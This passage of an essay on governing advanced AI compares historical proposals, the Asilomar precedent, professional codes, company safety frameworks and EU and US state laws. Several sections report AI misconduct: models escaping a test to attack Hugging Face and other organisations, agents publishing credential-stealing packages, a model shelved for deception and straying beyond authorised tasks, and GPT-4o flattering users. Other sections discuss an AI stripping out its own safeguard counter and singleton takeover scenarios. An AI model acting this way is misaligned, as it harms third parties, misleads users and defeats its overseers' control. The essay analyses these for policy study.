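| California and New York laws (2025) | Total training computation | 10²⁶ operations | About 3,200 years of work |

The executive order was the one in which President Biden required reports from developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

An inspector can check a machine's speed before anyone switches it on, but the total number of operations depends on how long the developer runs it, which the inspector has to learn from records or estimate. However, a developer can stay under a speed limit by using a slower machine for longer. Two years at half of N produce as many operations as one year at N. Unlike training thresholds, speed limits also apply to people who only run a finished AI. In a hard takeoff, a finished system running on many fast machines might be the main danger.

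All the current thresholds are far too high to cover a small group. The private group of 2003, using its 20 desktops, would have taken about 1.6 million years to reach the European threshold.

### Would a happiness rule have made AI safer?

A government could have adopted Hibbard's threshold without his rule about happiness. For instance, it could have licensed large machines and left their goals to the inspectors. A wrong threshold would make the law cover the wrong machines, which a better number would fix, but a wrong rule about happiness would make every legal project build machines with the same wrong value.

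The worst problem is that signs of happiness can exist without happiness. A machine rewarded for smiling faces could give everyone a drug that makes them smile. Yudkowsky made this objection in a 2008 book chapter, where he imagined an AI filling space with microscopic smiling faces.

Hibbard had expected learning to solve this problem. A baby first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth and milk, then connects those values to a rich understanding of her as it grows up. He thought an AI that began with simple measures of happiness would likewise come to understand what makes people happy in the long term. This is possible, but nothing in the draft regulation required it, and a more intelligent machine might instead find more efficient ways to produce smiles.

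Developers now use a milder version of Hibbard's method. They collect people's opinions of an AI's answers, train a program to predict those opinions and use its predictions as a reward. This has made AI systems much more helpful, but it has also taught some of them to flatter users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model agreed with users and praised them too much. Users had approved of individual answers but didn't want a model that flattered them, and OpenAI said a new reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed to the problem.

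Hibbard had already answered other objections to the value rule in his message of 26 May. One objection was that an AI devoted to human happiness could be no more intelligent than humans. He replied that people always want more, so there would be no limit to the intelligence it could use in serving them. Some people thought an AI should care about all beings, but he did not trust such an AI because it might decide humanity was too violent to keep.

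Some people also pointed out that not every design used reinforcement, though Hibbard believed that all real intelligence was reinforcement learning underneath. Today's large language models make this a serious problem for the rule, because they first learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and rewards based on people's opinions usually come later. Under a literal reading, a developer would have to stop training almost every such model or argue that predicting words was not a reinforcement value at all.

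The draft gives some support to both men. Hibbard showed that an advocate of regulation could write a specific rule, and his threshold resembles later law. But Yudkowsky had predicted that lawmakers would choose a rule that sounded right and was wrong, and the happiness requirement would probably have been an example if Congress had passed the draft in 2003.

### The European Union's powers since August 2026

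The nearest thing to Hibbard's agency today is the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control over the model. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that since August 2026 the office has been able to ask a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office could also get access to models and run its own tests, but that it needed more money, expertise and political support. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

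AI companies gave the office its first difficult cases that summer. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents were involved, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google reported a similar incident in September.

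Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in Dublin on 14 October that the office had "started enforcing these rules". On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

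These cases may fail because the law may not apply to research at all, a question neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky raised. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* quotes the Act, which "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act was product legislation, built around the moment a company offers something for sale, and that experts disagreed on how the office's powers applied before then.

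The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that a company's duties last from the start of a model's "large pre-training run until its retirement". If that is right, a company that intends to sell a model in Europe has to manage the model's risks during training. LawAI adds that the Act requires companies to test their most powerful models, including by simulating attacks, so it would be odd if the tests fell outside the law.

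In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's duty to report may have depended on a release date. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act's reporting rules, including the internal model's part in it. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

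The definition of a "serious incident" causes more trouble. The EU wrote the definition for finished products, before adding rules on general-purpose models, so it covers deaths, damage to critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. Hacking a company does not clearly fit, since "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, also include serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

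Even a clear victory for the Commission might not change much inside a laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He suggested regulators might require a company to keep its models off the internet until it had solved its safety problems. That would be closer to Hibbard's embedded inspectors than to a recall, because it would control how people did the research. A group that built an AI only for its own use, and never offered it to anyone in Europe, would have a good argument that most of these powers did not apply to it.

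### What do US state laws require?

Congress has not created an agency for advanced AI, although the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 would create one. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as focused on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. California's law took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

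New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and in November the attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The public will not be able to obtain the incident reports under the state's public records law.

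A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million. The maximum first fine would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and the largest developers take in many times that amount.

These laws avoid most of Yudkowsky's objections because they require much less than Hibbard proposed. An official can tell whether a company has registered or sent a report on time without understanding its AI, and the states do not tell developers what values to give a machine. A company does not need approval from New York's office before it builds a design, so a developer can follow the rules and still create something dangerous.

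The details of a reporting rule can also exclude the incidents that worry people most. California defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require physical harm to someone or, in one case, very large property damage. If a foreign government stole a company's most powerful model, the company would have to report the theft only if it led to injury or death. LawAI recommends making companies report thefts, escapes and attacks by AI models when they happen, even if no one is hurt. It also wants the state to be able to demand records and testimony, because California now receives little more than a short description of each incident.

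The 10²⁶ threshold has the weakness that Hibbard illustrated with Novamente. LawAI expects more efficient methods to soon let models below the threshold overtake today's most powerful ones. It is not publicly known whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack was above it. LawAI proposes keeping the threshold to decide which companies the law covers, but requiring those companies to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including unfinished ones.

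## Could researchers have governed themselves?

Hibbard wanted outsiders to make the rules for AI. Many scientists thought that researchers could make better rules themselves, and they usually cited the success of the Asilomar meeting. In February 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on limits for a new kind of genetic experiment. The Biological Weapons Convention, one of Joy's precedents, came into force a month later. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that individual scientists organised the Asilomar meeting, while states negotiated the treaty.

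The House Committee on Science gave its members the same example in a briefing paper before Sherman's hearing. The paper quoted a National Academy of Sciences review that contrasted molecular biologists, who had tried to deal with public concerns, with people in nuclear power and genetically modified food who had ignored those concerns and "suffered the consequences".

### How a voluntary pause became a condition of funding

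In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of his students described the plan at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts what followed. Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from 1975, so he had a stake in the outcome.

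The next year, researchers found an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which join easily to any other DNA cut the same way. This made it much simpler to splice genes from different species (recombinant DNA). At a conference in June 1973, two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

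In July 1974, the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The committee also asked the director of NIH to appoint advisers who would write guidelines, so the scientists' main funder was involved from the start.

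About 150 people came to Asilomar, roughly 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. On the last evening, lawyers warned them about negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers stayed up all night writing a statement, and Berg called a vote on it as the lunch bell rang. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Stanley Cohen, whose own experiments had helped start the debate, protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

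On Friday, the day after the vote, NIH's new advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Biologists in those laboratories had to follow the rules even if they had voted against the statement.

NIH published full guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory for harmless organisms to one with airlocks and protective clothing. Fredrickson insisted on guidelines instead of regulations because he could revise guidelines more quickly as the science changed. Scientists followed them out of professional duty and fear of losing their grants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, and none passed.

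NIH did use its power. In December 1977, it barred Charles Thomas, a Harvard biochemist who had attended Asilomar, from spending his grant on recombinant DNA research because he had missed the deadline for filing a safety agreement. He could still use the money for other research, according to *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977). NIH noticed the missing agreement only after an environmental group asked it to investigate him.

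In a more serious case, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used recombinant genes in experiments on people in Israel and Italy in the summer of 1980, without permission from UCLA or NIH. NIH withheld $162,283 in funding, according to the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). NIH had no authority over a hospital in Israel, but it could stop paying for the same scientist's work in California. Grant conditions can therefore influence research abroad that is often beyond the reach of criminal law.

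At a university that receives NIH money for this research, everyone who does such work also has to follow the rules, even on projects with other funding, according to training slides from the University of Oregon. If someone breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end the institution's awards for the research. It can also require its advance approval for every such project there, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. One careless scientist can hold up all such research at a university, which gives colleagues a reason to watch each other.

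Other federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), adopted the guidelines. NSF's inspector general once investigated a scientist whose published experiments seemed to lack the necessary approvals. The office found that he had broken no rule, because the work had taken place at two universities and none of the experiments at his own needed approval (NSF Office of Inspector General, 2021).

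Some critics thought NIH was the wrong regulator. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff argued that an agency could not properly regulate research it was also paying for. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend their riskier experiments while a citizens' board studied the question. The council then let them resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*. In 1978 the government added members of the public to NIH's advisory committee. Fredrickson doubted they would understand the science, but later decided they had helped calm the dispute.

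### Why the method did not fit AI

Berg's committee could name the experiments it wanted people to stop. Their danger was unproven, and no new epidemic came out of these laboratories in the following three decades, but any competent biologist could tell whether an experiment joined an animal virus to a self-copying piece of DNA. Nobody in 2003 could say which AI experiment would be dangerous. NIH could also learn from experience, and it relaxed its rules on *E. coli* in 1979 after several years of contained experiments had done no harm. An AI researcher who expected a hard takeoff could not count on several years of harmless trials.

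Recombinant DNA research required trained staff and a laboratory, and much of the field's elite fitted into a chapel at Asilomar. Even fewer people openly aimed at general intelligence, but they did not need a recognised laboratory. Useful ideas might also come from any of the hundreds of university departments and companies working on ordinary AI, whose staff did not think the rules concerned them.

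The biologists depended on one funder. DARPA had once held a comparable position in American AI research, but it had never funded most of the small projects aimed at general intelligence. The private group of 2003 had a wealthy donor and no grant to lose.

AI researchers were also under less pressure to govern themselves than the biologists at Asilomar had been. Lawyers had warned the biologists that others would write the rules if they did not, and Congress soon tried to do so. After Sherman's hearing, AI researchers could expect Congress to do no more than study the issue.

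### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute's code for nanotechnology was much more detailed than anything for AI. Twelve people, including Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and the law professor Glenn Reynolds, drafted it at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. They were still debating whether it was ready for a wide audience when Joy's essay appeared. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. The institute then put a revised version online for comment.

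The code was for researchers and companies that might one day build machines molecule by molecule. Its central rule, which Kurzweil had cited, prohibited devices that could copy themselves in a natural environment. A designer could follow it by using Merkle's broadcast architecture or by making a device depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. The code also required any device that could copy itself to leave records that people could use to trace it.

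Another rule was meant to keep devices from evolving. If a device carries its own blueprint, a copying error might occasionally produce a version that spreads better, as a mutation can in bacteria. The guidelines therefore recommended encrypting the blueprint, so that a copy with any error in it would decode to a random string and the device could build nothing. An inspector could test this by changing a small part of the stored blueprint and checking that the device stopped working.

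The Foresight Institute said that anyone who ignored the code should, "if possible", lose access to the industry's patents, technology and markets. Companies that followed it might get cheaper insurance. Neither incentive could work yet, because the industry didn't exist and the institute had no advanced technology of its own to withhold.

The drafters argued that even a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it. This is a reasonable objection to a ban, but it applies even more strongly to a voluntary code, which the same people would be free to ignore.

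They cited the NIH guidelines as proof that self-regulation works, because private researchers had kept submitting their plans for review even though they did not have to. But according to the National Library of Medicine, the FDA and other agencies used their regulatory powers to make private laboratories comply. A company that hoped to sell a drug had good reason to cooperate with the FDA, even if cooperation was nominally optional.

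In 2004 Neil Jacobstein, who led the revisions, turned the code into three scorecards, on which professionals, industry and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 (none) to 5 (high). Nobody would check the scores or penalise non-compliance. In the sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), Jacobstein argued that professional ethics and "soft law" were at least as good as "hard law" at preventing unsafe practices, but he described them as a first line of defence and accepted that laws might also be necessary.

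The institute had hoped that organisations sponsoring the research would adopt the code. Jacobstein admitted this had been difficult because the text openly discussed long-term risks and possible regulation of industry. People who write a voluntary code need the consent of those it would restrain, so they have a reason to remove the parts that matter most.

### SIAI's Guidelines on Friendly AI

SIAI wrote its own guidelines in 2001 to accompany *Creating Friendly AI*. They were for programmers on any AI project, and recommended design features that a project might soon need if its AI was to become Friendly later. Some dealt with how an AI should handle changes to its highest goal or mistakes by its programmers. Another called for an AI that could model the process that had created it, which might help it notice its makers' mistakes.

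A project that ignored SIAI's guidelines faced no penalty. In his reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not intend the guidelines to make programmers do anything against their will. SIAI could only try to persuade other projects to follow them, or build its own AI first.

Yudkowsky argued that persuasion might be enough. He predicted that making an AI Friendly would add less than a tenth to the programming effort needed to build it. If so, a rival that skipped this work would save so little effort that differences in talent or money would probably matter more, and a responsible project could follow the guidelines without losing the race.

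But Yudkowsky also wrote that this would stop being true if computing power became so cheap that projects could find an AI by brute force. Safety would then become the largest part of the programmers' work, and a project that "cheated" by leaving it out would finish before the others. He saw a similar problem with a "controlled ascent", in which programmers slow down an AI's self-improvement to make sure it stays Friendly. A project two years ahead of its rivals could spend six months on this, but one with a month's lead could not, however conscientious its staff were. So the guidelines were most likely to fail when they would matter most, with several projects close to success.

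Yudkowsky explained his doubts about enforcement by comparing his guidelines with Foresight's. It is fairly easy to check that a replicator's blueprint is encrypted, but he saw no way to check whether programmers had avoided rationalisation, or inventing respectable reasons for what they already wanted to believe. For example, programmers who simply like being in charge might teach an AI that it should obey them because they are wise. If the AI became more intelligent, it might see through this explanation and begin to doubt everything else they had taught it. The programmers might not know that they had rationalised, so an inspector who interviewed them would learn nothing.

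He preferred informal pressure to formal requirements. People who understood the theory would judge how well a project was doing and tell its programmers. A list of design features and tests could help them, but they would also use their own judgement. He also had an ethical reason for this preference, since he thought that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" was a poor way to run a society.

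A critic who understands the work can object to a bad design even if it breaks no rule, as Pollack did when he telephoned Berg. Yudkowsky's critics tended to overlook this advantage of informal pressure. But Pollack knew about the experiment because a student had described it openly, and Berg cared what other biologists thought of him. Informal pressure cannot influence a project that keeps its work secret, or a programmer who thinks the critics are fools. Very few people in 2003 understood Yudkowsky's theory well enough to apply any pressure, and most of them were connected with SIAI.

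Hibbard distrusted good intentions and also objected to the guidelines' wording. They used terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without exact definitions, so a wealthy company could define these terms to suit itself and still claim to follow the guidelines. Yudkowsky conceded that the theory was incomplete and called it alarming that he could not yet specify everything.

Hibbard had the better argument on this point, at least about large organisations. Vague language does little harm among people who share an aim and can argue about what it means, but it does much more when a company has billions of dollars at stake and is the only one judging whether it has complied. Hibbard also thought that SIAI's members had contempt for ordinary voters. Even a perfectly careful group of researchers would have been deciding for billions of people who had not chosen them.

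### Codes for programmers and roboticists

Computing already had general professional codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for people who work with computers, was using a code it had adopted in 1992. Members had to avoid harming others and thoroughly evaluate computer systems, including their possible risks. The ACM could expel members for gross misconduct.

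Losing ACM membership was a small penalty, since a programmer could keep working without it. Texas had begun to license software engineers in 1998, but the ACM opposed licensing as premature. The ACM's code also gave no guidance on machines more intelligent than people. A researcher at SIAI who wanted to build one and Joy, who wanted the work to stop, could both sincerely claim to be avoiding harm.

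European roboticists began a separate effort in January 2004, when Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian robotics researcher, organised a symposium on "roboethics" in Sanremo. He used the term for the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, as opposed to moral rules for the robots to follow. A research network funded by the European Commission supported a workshop in Genoa in 2006, which led to the *Roboethics Roadmap*. The roadmap surveyed the problems that different kinds of robots might cause, from factory machines to weapons, and was meant to start a discussion among researchers and the public.

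The roadmap looked about ten years ahead and described it as premature to deal in any depth with robots that might develop consciousness or free will, so it offered little to anyone worried about superhuman machines. It contained no binding rules. The Commission was paying for much of the research and might have turned some of the roadmap's ideas into grant conditions, as NIH did in 1975, but the roboticists had not named any experiments they wanted stopped.

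### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

Mainstream AI researchers came closest to an Asilomar of their own with a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up the panel in 2008 and led it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. They asked the panel to consider, among other things, whether research guidelines would be useful, according to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*.

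The panel had 25 members, all established researchers, and 19 of them met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. Its members gave it the professional standing that SIAI lacked, but they did not include Joy, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Hibbard or Goertzel, who had spent the decade arguing about how to control a superhuman machine.

Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the panel's findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Panel members were generally sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some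 also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could study how likely it was.

Two other groups on the panel looked at nearer-term problems. One warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to make malicious software that could learn about its victims for a long time and then act in secret. Its members knew of no such attacks but recommended working on defences before any occurred. The other group discussed who should pay when an autonomous system causes unexpected damage, and how people might respond to machines that appear to have feelings.

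The interim report proposed no limits on research and explained why the meeting differed from the one in 1975. The biologists had met during a moratorium, soon after a sudden advance. AI had made steady progress that its own researchers found rather disappointing, and much of the sense of urgency came from outside the field. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that members had found the outside warnings too alarmist and saw no great need for immediate action.

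This was a reasonable judgement given the evidence in 2009, three years before deep learning began its rapid rise. But it shows a weakness of leaving the decision to a profession. Researchers who think a danger is remote will not restrict their own work to prevent it, and the people who disagree with them may not be included in the discussion. Selman reported that five years later many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see. By then, companies were hiring many of the best researchers, and a professional society had even less influence over what they built.

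The panel did have one lasting result, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long series of studies on the effects of AI. Horvitz (2014) traces the project back to the panel. The project's reports, like the panel's, have been advisory.

### Company safety frameworks and GPT-6.1 Astra

Self-regulation in the 2020s has mostly come from companies. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. The frameworks differ in detail, but in each the company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If those abilities exceed a certain level, the company promises to add stronger safeguards before it releases the model or, in some cases, develops it further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks.

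These are more specific than SIAI's guidelines or the ACM's code, and the companies that wrote them have the power to carry them out, but also to rewrite them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Yudkowsky had described this problem in 2001, when he worried about a project that cheated.

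In September 2026, OpenAI gave the best evidence so far that a company will sometimes obey its own rules even when they hold back a product. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

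The rule stopped a flagship product weeks before its launch, so it was not purely decorative. The case also weakens Hibbard's assumption that only a government could make a wealthy organisation hold back. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. If its managers had lowered the standard in September, outsiders might never have known that the model would have failed the old one. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A company that had to wait two years while a rival took its customers would face a much harder choice.

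The decision was about releasing a model that OpenAI had already built, whereas Berg's committee had asked biologists to stop before they did the experiment. A rule about which models customers may use would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because an internal model carried out most of it.

California has begun to turn these promises into legal duties, much as NIH did with the Asilomar statement. Under its 2025 law, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer can still weaken its framework without penalty if the new version covers the subjects the law lists and the developer publishes it, with reasons for the change, within 30 days.

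## Could the first project to succeed have set the rules?

Governments, agencies and professional societies had no clear way to stop a private AI group in 2003. SIAI thought such a group might solve the problem of dangerous AI. If a hard takeoff followed the first success, whoever built the first superhuman machine would have more influence over the future than any government. A Friendly machine could then protect everyone from worse ones. On this view, the right project did not need anyone's permission, as long as it came first.

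### Why a few people might have been enough

Under a policy SIAI called selective support, its supporters would speed up the technology they most wanted to arrive first instead of trying to stop the others. Yudkowsky argued that this does some good from the first supporter onwards, whereas a campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough political power to pass one. A $1,000 donation to SIAI in 2001, for example, paid for a little research on Friendly AI even if nobody else gave anything. SIAI started its own project, urged other projects to adopt Friendly AI and spread its theory as widely as it could.

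In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group refuses, and he thought Joy's ban would fail this way. A majority strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters, and can work for people who will spend decades building a movement. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task. He wrote that raising $100 million is hard, but much easier than achieving a worldwide political change. The private group of 2003, with its $500,000, would have needed 200 times as much.

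Yudkowsky thought a majority strategy could work for AI if the first AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from an unfriendly minority. Legislators could then make researchers report their safety methods, or punish those whose machines did damage, and society would survive the occasional failure. This was a concession, since he had dismissed regulation in 2001. But he doubted that the conditions would hold, and he planned for a world in which the first AI had to be Friendly.

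SIAI also had a reason to expect the right people to lead. Yudkowsky thought that building an AI required intelligence far above human ability, but that the requirement was slowly falling as computers improved. He therefore expected the first AI to come from the cleverest of the current teams, which he also trusted most on safety.

His picture leaves out differences in money. A company with a thousand times as much computing power as its rivals may not need the cleverest staff. A team that can build an AI quickly also may not be willing to slow down and check it. SIAI's own *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) later warned of an arms race that might go to "the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed".

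### The Sysop Scenario

Once a Friendly AI became far more intelligent than people, it would have to decide how much power to take. Yudkowsky accepted that it might be right to take none, but he expected it to take a great deal and become a "Sysop", a word for the person who runs a computer system. It would act as a single operating system for the Solar System, enforcing a few basic protections and otherwise keeping out of sight. People could do as they liked with the matter they owned, but if someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the Sysop would refuse, much as a computer reports an "illegal operation".

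He had two reasons for wanting one Sysop instead of many independent machines. If each new superintelligence ran its own territory, one of them would eventually attack the others. For example, if each had a one in 52 chance of being an attacker, a group of 36 would more likely than not include at least one. If instead defences were too strong for any attacker, the ruler of a territory could create and torture trillions of conscious beings, and nobody outside could rescue them.

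A single Sysop would solve both problems, but the first card would then decide everything. The Sysop would also have most of the five parts of authority more completely than any government. It could make rules for everyone and foresee and prevent every violation, so it would hardly need penalties. It could not, however, get legitimacy from intelligence or force, as it could the other parts.

The Sysop is an example of a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. It could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom thought that the world would more likely than not have a singleton eventually,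 and that a decisive lead in AI could produce one.

Bostrom thought a singleton could stop arms races and prevent a ruinous scramble to colonise space. But he also thought a bad singleton with good enough surveillance might last for ever. Unlike an ordinary state, it would have no neighbours to overtake it, intervene, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live.

He also suggested that a singleton created before anyone gained a decisive lead might share the benefits more fairly than one set up by the winner of a race. This is a good argument against leaving the matter to the first project, but creating a singleton in advance would take the kind of worldwide political change that SIAI considered too difficult.

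### What SIAI's plan depended on

The plan depended most on a hard takeoff, a sudden rise in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that the main obstacle to powerful AI was software, so by the time someone wrote the right program, there might be plenty of fast computers to run many copies of it. They admitted that researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, which could slow the machine's progress, but they still thought a hard takeoff was likely.

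Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disagreed in a long exchange published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for a hard takeoff.) Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements in many places. He thought competitors would buy or copy these improvements, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

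If Hanson is right, the first project to succeed gets a valuable product and a temporary lead. Everyone else still has courts, police and armies, and will soon have AIs of their own. Yudkowsky conceded much of this in his 2003 reply to Hibbard, writing that he might regard AI without a hard takeoff as "ordinary politics". Without a hard takeoff, then, people would need laws and agencies. Competition in the 2020s has looked more like Hanson's forecast, with several companies releasing similar systems within months of one another. But these companies also use AI for more and more of their own research, so a takeoff remains possible.

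The machine's design also had to work the first time. Software companies usually release a program, wait for complaints and fix the faults, but a superhuman machine with the wrong goals might not let anyone fix it. Yudkowsky recommended a simple safeguard to every project whose AI could improve itself. For example, an AI that normally made 1,000 improvements a day would stop improving itself and call the programmers if it made 50,000 without their approval, and would shut down if the count still reached 51,000.

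This safeguard was easy to add and required no new theory, but Yudkowsky called it "makeshift". The counter could miss a small number of very large improvements, and an AI that could read its own code might remove it, perhaps mistaking it for a bug. If a design failed during slow progress, other people might have time to limit the damage, but if it failed in a hard takeoff, SIAI would have caused the disaster it wanted to prevent.

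Finally, a careful project had to succeed first. If a careless one had done so, SIAI's research would have helped only if the winner chose to use it. Yudkowsky nevertheless kept to the local strategy for years. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he says that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, and sums up his institute's mission as "just go do it".

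He has since abandoned this approach. By 2025 he wanted a binding worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*. He still considered some of Anthropic's employees "noticeably better than the pack", but said this made no difference and that the law should treat all developers the same way.

### An AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes

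If one machine was going to decide so much, someone had to choose its goals. Yudkowsky had put the question to himself in a 2001 list of questions and answers: "Who are you to decide what 'Friendliness' is?" He replied, "Absolutely nobody!" He wanted an AI that could think about morality at least as well as any human and would eventually give its programmers' opinions no more weight than anyone else's.

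Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) described how this might work in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He distinguished what people choose from what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky called Fred's underlying wish for box B his volition.

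The AI would model people's minds on a huge scale and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". Then it would look for agreement among those wishes. Strength of feeling would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent. The AI would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it.

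Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point. The AI would first predict what kind of system humanity would want to run, and could then replace itself with that system. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that some of his rules about agreement might make such a change too difficult, and he added a correction.

Yudkowsky did not guarantee a good result. If 80 per cent of people were still selfish after the extrapolation, they might vote to ignore the other 20 per cent. A critic suggested that some rights should be beyond any vote, but Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the machine. He thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that fixing the result in advance would amount to taking over the world.

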